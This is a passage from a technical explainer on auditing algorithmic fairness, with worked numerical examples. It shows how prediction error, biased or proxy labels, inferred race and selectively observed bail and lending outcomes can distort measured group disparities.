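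$$(0.85 - 0.45) \times (0.235 - 0.138) \approx 0.039.$$

The first factor is the effect of the true outcome on the chance of release. The second is the difference between the groups in how often a "safe" prediction is wrong, which would be zero if predictions were equally reliable in both groups. But Chouldechova's proof, which came up in the COMPAS dispute, shows that this difference can't be zero if an imperfect model has equal error rates in both groups and their misconduct rates differ.

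The gap among defendants predicted safe would disappear only if the model flagged 84% of the true cases in group B while still flagging 70% in group W. If it flagged only 50% in group B, the gap would grow to 8 points. Prediction error whose size or direction differs between groups is called differential error and, as these examples show, it can make an audit better or worse.

In *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, Zhang and Lee (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, adjusting for a mismeasured variable removes only part of the distortion that adjusting for the true one would remove, so the plug-in estimate lies between the raw gap and the true disparity. The measurement error must be unrelated to group and decision once the true value is known. The chance of release and the groups' shares must each move in one direction as the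 true value increases, and higher measured values must go with higher true ones. In the example, which meets these conditions, judges release 73% of group W and 67% of group B, a raw gap of 6 points. The plug-in estimate is 4.5 points, and the true disparity is zero.

The theorem also applies to auditors who compare defendants within broad bands of risk, such as 20% to 40%. Even if they know everyone's risk exactly, one group may have higher average risk within each band, and this difference will leave some of the raw gap in place.

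Partial adjustment can also reverse the sign of the estimated disparity. Suppose the judges slightly favour group B, releasing 87% of its members who would behave well and 47% of those who would not. The true disparity is now 2 points in favour of group B, but the plug-in estimate is 2.5 points in favour of group W.

Keeping probabilities instead of yes/no labels doesn't necessarily help. The auditor could assign each defendant in group W whom the model predicts to be safe a 13.8% probability of misconduct, the actual rate among them, and do the same for the other three combinations of group and prediction. These probabilities are correct on average in both groups, but the plug-in estimate is still 4.5 points. For every 1,000 defendants in group W, they imply about 200 cases of misconduct among those released, when the true number is 135. The probabilities don't account for the fact that,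 among defendants with the same prediction, judges more often release those who would behave well.

### The zero-residual condition

Probabilities are safe to plug in if they give the right totals in the places where the audit uses them. Let $\hat p$ be a person's predicted probability and $e = Y^* - \hat p$ the residual. The true disparity depends on two unknown averages for each group, the mean outcome $\mu_g$ and the joint moment $\rho_g$, which is the share of the group who have $Y^*=1$ and get a favourable recommendation. The plug-in estimate replaces $Y^*$ with $\hat p$ in both, so its errors are

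$$\mu_g - E[\hat p \mid G=g] = E[e \mid G=g]$$

$$\rho_g - E[T\hat p \mid G=g] = E[T e \mid G=g].$$

The plug-in estimate equals the true disparity if both right-hand sides are zero in each group, meaning that the residual averages zero over the whole group and over its favoured members. Individual predictions can still be badly wrong, as long as the errors cancel out within both of these sets. Errors in different terms could also offset each other by chance, but an auditor can't count on that.

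Gao and Gronsbell (2025) state this condition for audits of medical algorithms in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. They also require the product of the residual and the algorithm's score to average zero, but this is necessary only for certain measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and outcome).

An algorithm that uses only the recorded characteristics $X$ satisfies the condition if the auditor's predictor is the true conditional mean, $\hat p = E[Y^* \mid X, G]$. By definition, the residual then averages zero among people with the same group and the same $X$. These people also get the same recommendation, because $T$ depends only on $X$. Averaging over all values of $X$ gives

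$$E[T e \mid G=g] = E\big[\,T(X)\, E[e \mid X, G=g] \,\big|\, G=g\big] = 0,$$

and the same calculation without $T$ shows that $E[e \mid G=g]=0$.

A hypothetical algorithm recommends release for everyone without a pending charge. In both groups, the risk of misconduct is 0.2 without a pending charge and 0.7 with one.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No pending charge, recommended for release | 800 people, 160 with $Y^*=1$ | 600 people, 120 with $Y^*=1$ |
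| Pending charge, recommended for detention | 200 people, 140 with $Y^*=1$ | 400 people, 280 with $Y^*=1$ |
| **Release rate where $Y^*=0$** | 640/700 = 91.4% | 480/600 = 80.0% |
| **Release rate where $Y^*=1$** | 160/300 = 53.3% | 120/400 = 30.0% |

The true disparity is 15.6 points. An auditor who uses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 gets exactly this number without knowing how any individual would behave, because multiplying each cell's probability by its size gives the correct count (for example, 0.2 × 800 = 160). This argument doesn't apply to judges, who can treat people with identical files differently after seeing them in court.

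An auditor with some true outcomes can meet the condition without knowing the true conditional mean. Gao and Gronsbell fit a separate logistic regression for each group and include a constant and $T$ among its inputs. Fitting a logistic regression makes the residuals in the sample sum to zero when multiplied by any one of the inputs. Including the constant therefore makes the residuals average zero over the group, and including $T$ makes them average zero among the favoured. In a large random sample, this works even if the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

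Without this safeguard, more data can make the conclusions worse. In simulations with 400 known outcomes and 20,000 unknown ones, Gao and Gronsbell tested an older method that converts scores into probabilities using a curve with a fixed form. When the data violated the method's assumptions, it substantially underestimated the gap between groups, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 known outcomes, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

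### How the condition fails

**Missing inputs.** An auditor may not have all the data the algorithm uses. Suppose the auditor of the pending-charge algorithm has no data on pending charges and can only assign everyone their group's average risk, 0.3 in group W and 0.4 in group B. The residual still averages zero over each group, but not among the favoured. In group B, for example, the predictions imply 240 cases of misconduct among the 600 people recommended for release, twice the true number. The true disparity is still 15.6 points, but the plug-in estimate is 20, the same as the raw gap, because predictions that don't vary within a group can't explain any of the gap between groups.

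**Omitting group membership.** A predictor that omits group membership can be wrong about the risk in both groups, even if it uses everything else. Suppose defendants in group B without a pending charge have a risk of 0.27, while everyone else's risk stays the same. A model that ignores group would assign 0.23 to everyone without a pending charge, which is correct for the pooled population but too high for group W and too low for group B. The true disparity is now 14.3 points, and the plug-in estimate is 16.2. Most of the error is at $Y^*=1$, where the measured gap is 24 points and the true gap is 17.

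When files are incomplete, the same record can mean different things in different groups. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studied American public agencies, which often have medical claims for people with public insurance but not for the privately insured. A file with no doctor visits might belong to someone who is healthy or to someone with private insurance. In the paper's experiments with real data, such under-reporting usually widened disparities in whom a risk model selects, although in theory it can narrow them.

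An auditor of such a model may not need to restore the missing visits. If the algorithm and the auditor use the same incomplete records, the conditional mean of the outcome given those records and group membership still satisfies the zero-residual condition. But the auditor has to learn what an empty record implies in each group, which requires a predictor that includes group membership.

**Cutting probabilities into labels.** The auditor of the pending-charge algorithm might convert every probability above 0.5 to a yes and the rest to a no. All defendants without a pending charge would then count as harmless, although 160 of them in group W and 120 in group B would commit misconduct. In both groups, the algorithm releases everyone the auditor counts as harmless and detains everyone else, so the measured gap is zero instead of 15.6 points. This estimate is outside the range between the raw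 gap and the truth. Zhang and Lee's theorem doesn't rule that out here, because the prediction errors and the recommendations are related through their shared dependence on pending charges.

**Using the algorithm's own score as the truth.** An audit will repeat the algorithm's mistakes if it estimates outcomes with the algorithm's own risk scores, which are already available for everyone. Suppose that 200 of the 400 group B defendants with a pending charge face only a minor one and have a risk of 0.2, but the algorithm scores them at 0.7, like the other 200. Both groups then have a true misconduct rate of 30%, and the entire 20-point gap in recommendations is a disparity between people with the same true outcomes. An auditor who used the algorithm's scores would count 400 cases of misconduct in group B instead of 300, and report a disparity of only 15.6 points.

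Scores that are correct on average for each group at every value of $X$ would not distort the measured gap. But developers often leave group membership out of the inputs, as Arnold and colleagues did with race when they trained their algorithm for New York.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The residual in the zero-residual condition is the difference between the prediction and the true outcome, $Y^*$. If the training data record something other than $Y^*$, a model can predict the recorded values perfectly and still fail the condition. Testing the model on held-out records from the same data won't reveal the problem, because those records contain the same error.

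Suppose the authorities detect only three-quarters of misconduct in group W but all of it in group B. In the pending-charge example, the records would show 120 cases instead of 160 among group W defendants without a pending charge, and 105 instead of 140 among those with one. The release rate at $Y^*=1$ would still be correct, because 120/225 equals 160/300. But the records would include 75 people who committed misconduct among those who did not, which would lower group W's release rate at $Y^*=0$ from 91.4% to 87.7%. The auditor would report a disparity of 12.6 points instead of 15.6.

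The direction of the error depends on which cases go unrecorded. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this for COMPAS, a reoffending score for which the recorded outcome is rearrest. The paper cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor.

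In ProPublica's data, white defendants had a lower false positive rate (23%) and a higher false negative rate (48%) than Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete.

Moving these hidden reoffenders out of the "did not reoffend" category would raise the white false positive rate only if fewer than 23% of them had high-risk labels. Adding them to the "reoffended" category would lower the white false negative rate only if fewer than 48% had low-risk labels, which means more than 52% had high-risk labels. Both conditions can't be true, so correcting for hidden white reoffending can't shrink both racial gaps, though it could shrink one.

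Fogliato and colleagues then supposed that 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The gaps in COMPAS's error rates were then wider than the recorded ones for most of the ways in which COMPAS might have labelled the hidden reoffenders, although some commentators had argued that the gaps were merely a by-product of different rearrest rates. The data can't show how COMPAS actually labelled the hidden reoffenders. For some of the measures and assumptions the study considered, the true gap could even have the opposite sign to the recorded one.

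An audit that relies on recorded outcomes could pass an unfair algorithm or fail a fair one if recording errors differ between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if the rates of both false positives and false negatives in the records differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the records must violate it on the true outcomes, unless its output is unrelated to the records. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) points out that even the best possible classifier fails a test for equalized odds when recording errors differ between groups.

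#### Proxies for the true outcome

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a different quantity from the one of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill they were. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

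An auditor who treated cost as the true outcome would have compared Black patients with healthier white patients and could easily have missed the problem. The researchers found it by looking at signs of illness that did not depend on spending. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and active chronic conditions. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

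When a model is trained on a proxy, adding an input can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a model should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their example is a defendant's neighbourhood in a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have equally long criminal records but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because a larger share of them led to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested in future, so the model would use the neighbourhood to raise their estimated risk when it should lower it.

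If the audited algorithm uses neighbourhood, leaving it out of the predictor omits one of the algorithm's inputs, which can violate the zero-residual condition. But including it may introduce the error in the arrest data. No choice of inputs solves both problems, so the auditor needs a better measure of the outcome.

Human judgements can be poor proxies too. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) is about audits of people such as volunteer fact-checkers, where only a small number of cases have a reliable answer. If most of the fact-checkers share a prejudice, their majority vote will reflect it, and so will a model trained on their decisions. A model trained only on the reliable answers has little data to learn from. Dong and colleagues found that both approaches often performed poorly. They recommend getting the reliable answers from experts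 working under better conditions, such as a panel with plenty of time.

#### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive fairness measures are to label errors. They treated the labels in several public datasets as correct, then reversed some of them at random. Their main measure was calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, calculated separately for the largest and smallest groups.

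With the model kept fixed, reversing up to 30% of the labels in the test data changed calibration error more for the smaller group in every dataset. In a task to predict income, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Reversing labels in the training data instead produced the same pattern, and even a 5% error rate could significantly change the results for minority groups.

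Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels helped the majority more than the minority. In a test with images, where the minority made up 30% of the data, the majority's calibration held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the minority's was sensitive even to low rates of label error.

These experiments reversed labels at the same rate for everyone, so they probably understate the danger in settings like policing, where error rates differ by group. However, a small change in calibration error can be a large percentage change when the original error is small, and a change in one group's calibration doesn't translate directly into a change in $\Delta$.

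### When group membership is also a prediction

Many files don't record race. The online lender in the previous section had to estimate it, and health insurers lack it for most of their members. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to calculate the probability that someone with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that the CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Researchers later tested inferred race on mortgage data, where applicants' race is known, and found that using inferred race tended to exaggerate disparities.

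Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out why prediction error distorts the measured gap in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Auditors usually assigned a person to a racial group if the predicted probability of membership exceeded a threshold, and dropped people who didn't exceed it for any group. The paper's simplest example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A bank lends to everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points.

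With a threshold of 50%, the auditor assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group. The measured gap is 100 points because the 30 disadvantaged people who got loans now count as advantaged, and the 30 advantaged people who were refused now count as disadvantaged. These errors are correlated with loan outcomes because address predicts both race and income, and income determines who gets a loan.

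Random errors would have the opposite effect. If mistakes in assigning people to groups were unrelated to the bank's decisions, each assigned group would mix members of the two true groups, and the groups' approval rates would move closer together. With the same 30% error rate, the 40-point gap would shrink to 16. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) shows that in this case the error in the measured gap is proportional to the true gap and to the proxy's error rates.

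In audits of online advertising, errors in inferred race tend to hide disparities. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied audits that target two advertisements at the same audience and compare the racial make-up of the people who see each one. Their analysis and simulations showed that these errors can make an auditor miss a real difference, especially if the difference or the sample is small. They also cite a study of Uber users in which using inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities, but could still help find their direction.

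Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives exactly 40 points. The weighted estimate is correct if people with the same surname, address or other proxy information get favourable decisions equally often, whatever their group. An algorithm meets this condition if it uses only information that is also in the proxy model. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) cites the same result, which closely resembles the one for predicted outcomes.

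If the decision depends on anything else, the weighted estimate can be wrong in either direction. Chen and colleagues give another example with the same neighbourhoods, where the bank favours the disadvantaged group within each one:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, rich neighbourhood | 70% | 80% |
| Approval rate, poor neighbourhood | 20% | 30% |
| **Approval rate overall** | 55% | 45% |

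The true gap is 10 points, but the threshold method gives 46 and the weighted method gives 18. If the bank had favoured the advantaged group within neighbourhoods, the weighted estimate would have been too low.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only location to predict race. The threshold method overestimated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method underestimated them. Most of the threshold method's error came from its estimates for minority applicants. It classified people as Black or Hispanic only if they lived where that group was concentrated, and the group's approval rates were lower there than elsewhere.

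Raising the threshold made the classifications more certain but increased the bias. It also excluded more applicants, from 6.5% at a threshold of 50% to 63% at 90%. Lower thresholds had less bias in this dataset because two errors partly offset each other, which may not happen in other datasets.

An auditor may have to predict both race and the true outcome. For an algorithm that uses only $X$, the weights still work in principle if the auditor knows the true probability of each group given $X$ and the true mean outcome given $X$ and group. But surname and address leave out most of what a lending algorithm uses, and an auditor whose outcome data don't include race can't directly estimate how outcomes differ between groups at the same $X$. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor who has decisions and outcomes in one dataset, race in another, and only proxies such as surname and address in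 both. They prove that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, many different disparities are consistent with the two datasets, and more data of the same kind would not determine which is correct.

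## When decision-makers knew things the data do not show

Most of the errors in the previous section could occur even if the recorded outcomes came from a random sample. Bail outcomes don't come from a random sample, because the court learns outcomes only for defendants whom judges release, and judges know things that clerks don't write down. A defendant may seem agitated at the hearing, or a lawyer may explain that the last missed court date fell during a hospital stay. If such information affects who is released and also helps to predict misconduct, released and detained defendants with identical files will differ in their risk of misconduct. Statisticians call this selection on unobservables, and it distorts predictions for the detained defendants, whose outcomes are missing.

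### What a model learns from released defendants

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal history. At their hearings, a relative or employer vouches for 600 of them, whose risk of misconduct is 20%. Nobody vouches for the other 400, whose risk is 60%. The judge releases the 600 and detains the 400, but the clerk doesn't record which defendants had someone vouch for them.

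A model trained on the released defendants finds 120 cases of misconduct among 600 people, so it assigns a risk of 20% to this kind of file. That is correct for the people the judge released. But 360 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct if released, or 36%, and among the detained the figure is 60%. As Arnold and colleagues put it in symbols, the model estimates $E[Y^* \mid X, D=1]$ when an accurate prediction would be $E[Y^* \mid X]$. The difference between the two is

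$$E[Y^* \mid X] - E[Y^* \mid X, D=1] = \Pr(D=0 \mid X)\,\big(E[Y^* \mid X, D=0] - E[Y^* \mid X, D=1]\big),$$

which in this case is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16. The error is larger for files that judges often reject, and for files where the hidden information says a lot about the outcome. It is zero if judges release everyone with that file, or if what they notice in court has nothing to do with misconduct.

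More data of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval. With ten million such defendants, the model would still estimate 20%. Testing the model on held-out cases won't reveal the problem either, because those cases are also released defendants, and 20% of them commit misconduct, just as the model predicts. The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses techniques that rely on an algorithm's confidence estimates, and makes the related point that nobody can check the accuracy of either humans or machines on the unlabelled cases.

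An auditor can't tell from the records whether there is a problem. In another court, everyone with this file might have a 20% risk, and the judge might release 600 of them for reasons unrelated to their conduct. That court would also record 600 releases, 120 cases of misconduct and 400 blanks. If the auditor could get hearing transcripts and add a column for whether someone vouched for the defendant, the model would learn the 20% risk for defendants someone vouched for and would no longer apply it to the others. But it would still have no outcomes for the others, since the judge detained them all.

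When judges use information missing from the data, the defendants they detain may be riskier or safer than their files suggest. For example, a judge who mistakes nervousness for a sign of guilt might detain people who are safer than average, and a model trained on released defendants would then overestimate the detained defendants' risk.

### Auditing judges

Arnold and colleagues note that an auditor of judges can calculate the joint moment $\rho_g$, the share of each group released by judges and later found to have committed misconduct, directly from the files. Judges' use of information missing from the data (selection on unobservables) can therefore distort the result only through the mean outcome $\mu_g$.

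Suppose a court has the following records.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 600 | 490 |
| Released, misconduct | 200 | 210 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 200 | 300 |
| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Judges released 80% of group W, of whom 25% committed misconduct, and 70% of group B, of whom 30% did. The auditor's model predicts that 40% of the detained defendants in each group would commit misconduct. This is higher than the rates among released defendants because detained defendants have worse records. The estimated mean outcomes are

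$$\hat\mu_W = \frac{200 + 0.4 \times 200}{1{,}000} = 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu_B = \frac{210 + 0.4 \times 300}{1{,}000} = 0.33.$$

The release rates at $Y^*=0$ are then 600/720, or 83.3%, in group W and 490/670, or 73.1%, in group B. At $Y^*=1$ they are 200/280 and 210/330, or 71.4% and 63.6%. Since 30.5% of all defendants have $Y^*=1$ by this estimate, the audit reports

$$\Delta = 0.695 \times 10.2 + 0.305 \times 7.8 \approx 9.5 \text{ points}.$$

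The model's predictions account for the detained defendants' worse records but not for what the judges saw in court. If the judges were good at recognizing high-risk defendants, the true rates could be much higher than 40%.

| Misconduct rate of the detained | Gap at $Y^*=0$ | Gap at $Y^*=1$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in both groups (the model's prediction) | 10.2 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| 60% in both groups | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
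| 50% in W, 70% in B | 1.2 | 16.7 | 6.8 |

Every line fits the court's records perfectly. On the last line, judges treat harmless defendants in the two groups almost identically, and nearly all of the disparity is among defendants who would commit misconduct. An auditor relying on the model would have told the court that the larger gap was among harmless defendants.

### When the audit overstates or understates the gap

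To see what determines the direction of the error, it helps to know how much of the raw gap a difference in misconduct rates can explain. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, derive a formula for this. Let $s_g$ be the release rate in group $g$ at $Y^*=0$ minus the release rate at $Y^*=1$. This measures how selective the judges are, meaning how much better a harmless defendant's chances are than those of someone who would commit misconduct. If $p_g$ is the group's share of all defendants, then

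$$\text{raw gap} - \Delta = (s_W\, p_B + s_B\, p_W)\,(\mu_B - \mu_W).$$

The first factor is an average of the judges' selectivity in the two groups, and the second is the difference in misconduct rates. If either is zero, the raw gap equals the true disparity. A plug-in estimate can get both factors wrong, as the next table shows for the same court. The raw gap there is 10 points. All columns after the first are in percentage points.

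| Misconduct rate of the detained | Average selectivity | $\mu_B-\mu_W$ | Part of raw gap explained | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in both (predicted) | 10.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 60% in both | 26.1 | 7 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 50% in W, 70% in B | 26.8 | 12 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 70% in W, 50% in B | 25.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 80% in W, 40% in B | 23.8 | −3 | −0.7 | 10.7 |

A model that misses the hidden risk of detained defendants makes the judges look less selective than they are, because it counts some of the people they rightly detained as harmless. If the true rate is 60% in both groups, this accounts for most of the error. The audit also understates the difference in misconduct rates, even though the model is wrong by the same 20 points in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that when an auditor uses predictions only for the rejected,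 the error in a group's average is the group's rejection rate times the average prediction error among its rejected members. The model therefore misses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points of misconduct in group W and 0.3 × 20 = 6 points in group B.

In a court like this one, where judges detain the riskier defendants and group B has the higher misconduct rate, an audit will overstate the disparity if the hidden risk is about equal in both groups or greater in group B. Both mistakes then cause the audit to explain too little of the raw gap.

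When the hidden risk is greater in group W, the two errors push the audit's estimate of $\Delta$ in opposite directions. If 70% of detained defendants in group W and 50% in the other group would commit misconduct, the errors cancel and the audit reports the right $\Delta$, although it gets both of the underlying gaps wrong (the true gaps are 14.3 points at $Y^*=0$ and 0.5 points at $Y^*=1$). With rates of 80% and 40%, group W is the riskier group, and the audit understates the disparity. The audit also understates the disparity when detained defendants are safer than the model predicts. For example, if 30% of them would commit misconduct in each group, the true disparity is 9.9 points.

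So the auditor can't assume that hidden information always makes the judges look worse than they are. The direction of the error depends on which group's detained defendants the model misjudges more, and the files don't contain that information. These five lines also don't cover every possibility that the records allow. The full range requires a separate calculation, which is in a later section.

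### Auditing an algorithm

When an auditor examines an algorithm's recommendations, both $\mu_g$ and $\rho_g$ are unknown. The joint moment now has two parts:

$$\rho_g = E[T D\, Y^* \mid G=g] + E[T(1-D)\,Y^* \mid G=g].$$

The first part covers people whom the algorithm recommended for release and the judge released, so the court has their outcomes. The second covers people whom the algorithm recommended for release but the judge detained. The algorithm's recommendation was based on their files, so there is a fair chance that the judge reacted to something outside the file. A model trained on released defendants is likely to underestimate their risk.

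Suppose that the court also has an algorithm, and that the detained defendants' true misconduct rate is 60% in both groups.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release, released | 700, of whom 140 with $Y^*=1$ | 550, of whom 130 with $Y^*=1$ |
| Recommended for release, detained | 100, predicted 30, actually 50 | 150, predicted 45, actually 75 |
| Recommended for detention, released | 100, of whom 60 with $Y^*=1$ | 150, of whom 80 with $Y^*=1$ |
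| Recommended for detention, detained | 100, predicted 50, actually 70 | 150, predicted 75, actually 105 |

The algorithm recommends releasing 80% of group W and 70% of group B, the same rates as the judges'. Its true disparity is 7.9 points, but an auditor who uses the model's predictions for everyone in jail will report 8.7 points.

If the auditor learns the true $\mu_W$ and $\mu_B$ but still takes $\rho_W$ and $\rho_B$ from the model, this would completely fix an audit of the judges. In the audit of the algorithm, it changes the estimated disparity from 8.7 points to 7.2, which is too small instead of too large. Because $\rho_g$ hasn't changed, the calculation assigns all the newly discovered cases of misconduct to people whom the algorithm would detain, making the algorithm seem better at identifying risky defendants than it is. An auditor who corrects one of the two quantities should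 therefore correct the other.

Some auditors avoid predictions by comparing recommendations only among released defendants, for whom $Y^*$ is known. In this example they would get 7.7 points, close to the truth. But Arnold and colleagues warn that this method is accurate only under strong conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice. Their estimate for New York was 1.2 points lower when they used only released defendants.

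Bail algorithms, like the auditor's model, usually learn from released defendants. An audited algorithm trained this way will underestimate risk for the same people as the auditor's model, for the same reason. Agreement between the two models about a detained defendant is therefore little evidence of how that defendant would have behaved.

### Ignorability

Many methods for dealing with missing outcomes assume that the problem described above doesn't exist. The assumption, called ignorability, is that once the recorded characteristics and the group are known, the decision carries no further information about the true outcome:

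$$Y^* \perp\!\!\!\perp D \mid X, G.$$

Different fields call this assumption "selection on observables", "unconfoundedness" or "missing at random". It implies that released and detained defendants from the same group with the same file have the same risk, so the auditor can apply a model trained on released defendants to detained ones.

Auditors also need a condition called positivity, that judges release at least some people with every kind of file in each group. Otherwise there are files for which the model has no outcomes to learn from. With both conditions, a large enough sample determines $\mu_g$ and $\rho_g$, and there are two standard ways of estimating them. One is to predict outcomes from $X$ and $G$ and average the predictions over the whole group. The other, inverse probability weighting, uses only the recorded outcomes but gives each one a weight. If judges release half of the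 defendants with a certain file, each released defendant counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person in jail. In symbols,

$$\mu_g = E\!\left[\frac{D\,Y}{\Pr(D=1 \mid X, G)} \,\middle|\, G=g\right],$$

where the blanks count as zero. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the two approaches in a method for checking how well a prediction model will perform on a new population. Combined estimators of this type have the advantage that they can be correct even if one of the two underlying models is wrong, either the one for outcomes or the one for decisions.

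This doesn't protect against hidden information, which makes both models misleading at once. In the example of 1,000 defendants with identical files, the outcome model predicts a 20% risk. With weighting, each of the 600 released defendants counts as 1/0.6 = 1.67 people, so the 120 cases of misconduct become 200 out of 1,000, or 20% again. The true figure is 36%, so agreement between the two methods isn't evidence that ignorability holds. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested directly from the observed data, while positivity can be partly tested, since an auditor can look for types of file that never lead to release.

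#### When the assumption is plausible

Bail judges treat people with identical files differently. If ignorability holds, either judges don't act on anything else they learn at the hearing, or that information doesn't help predict misconduct. The amount of hidden information varies between courts. According to Arnold and colleagues, bail hearings in New York City usually last a few minutes and take place by video link to the detention centre. The judge gets details of the charge and criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. An auditor who has all of these records in $X$ is in a better position than one who has only the charge, but still lacks what the judge learned from seeing and hearing the defendant.

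Doctors also know things about their patients that the data do not show. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* is a November 2026 paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) from electrocardiograms. It treats the decision to test a patient as depending on both the electrocardiogram and additional clinical information. An auditor therefore can't assume ignorability when the model uses only the electrocardiogram, but can after adding the hospital's notes to $X$ if those notes contain everything that influenced the decision to test.

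The ignorability assumption is most plausible when software made the decisions and the auditor has every input it used. A bank whose computer approves loans from a fixed list of recorded characteristics can't have acted on an applicant's manner. But if the computer rejects everyone below a certain score, no one below it has a repayment record, so positivity fails even though ignorability holds. Both conditions hold only if the bank approves some low-scoring applicants at random.

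Even then, an outcome is recorded only if the applicant also accepts the loan, and applicants know things about their finances that the bank doesn't, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Someone who expects to lose their job might accept an interest rate that a more secure applicant would refuse. The people with repayment records could then be riskier than other applicants with the same information on file.

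Positivity often fails in human decisions too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that assuming positivity is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because outcomes are never observed for the cases that humans find easiest to reject. In New York, judges almost always deny bail for murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug offences, but these made up about 0.8% of the cases that Arnold and colleagues studied. An auditor could leave out such a small group and report the exclusion, but leaving out a third of loan applicants would be harder to justify.

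### Research on selective labels

Economists studied selectively observed outcomes long before machine learning made them a common problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, cite Heckman (1979) and Manski (1989). The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a paper on whether algorithms could make better decisions than people. It allowed for hidden information that influences both decisions and outcomes, and proposed a method called contraction that uses differences between decision-makers. The researcher starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, uses the algorithm to detain more of them until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares the two failure rates. The records contain all the outcomes needed for this, but the comparison is fair only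 if the judges saw similar defendants. Contraction doesn't estimate $\Delta$, because it measures how often released defendants commit misconduct rather than how groups with the same true outcome fare.

Fairness researchers often went back to assuming ignorability. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) developed a method for finding the range of disparities among models that perform about as well as an existing one, which helps answer the legal question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They criticise the lending industry's "known good-bad" approach, in which analysts build and test a model using only approved applicants, because it can give highly misleading fairness results. Their method instead extends predictions from approved applicants to all applicants. In an audit of COMPAS, they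 found that the score produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any comparably accurate model in the set they searched. When outcomes are selectively recorded, as in lending, they explicitly assume that selection and outcome are unconfounded given the recorded data. If loan officers used other information, a model that appears as accurate as the existing one may actually be less accurate.

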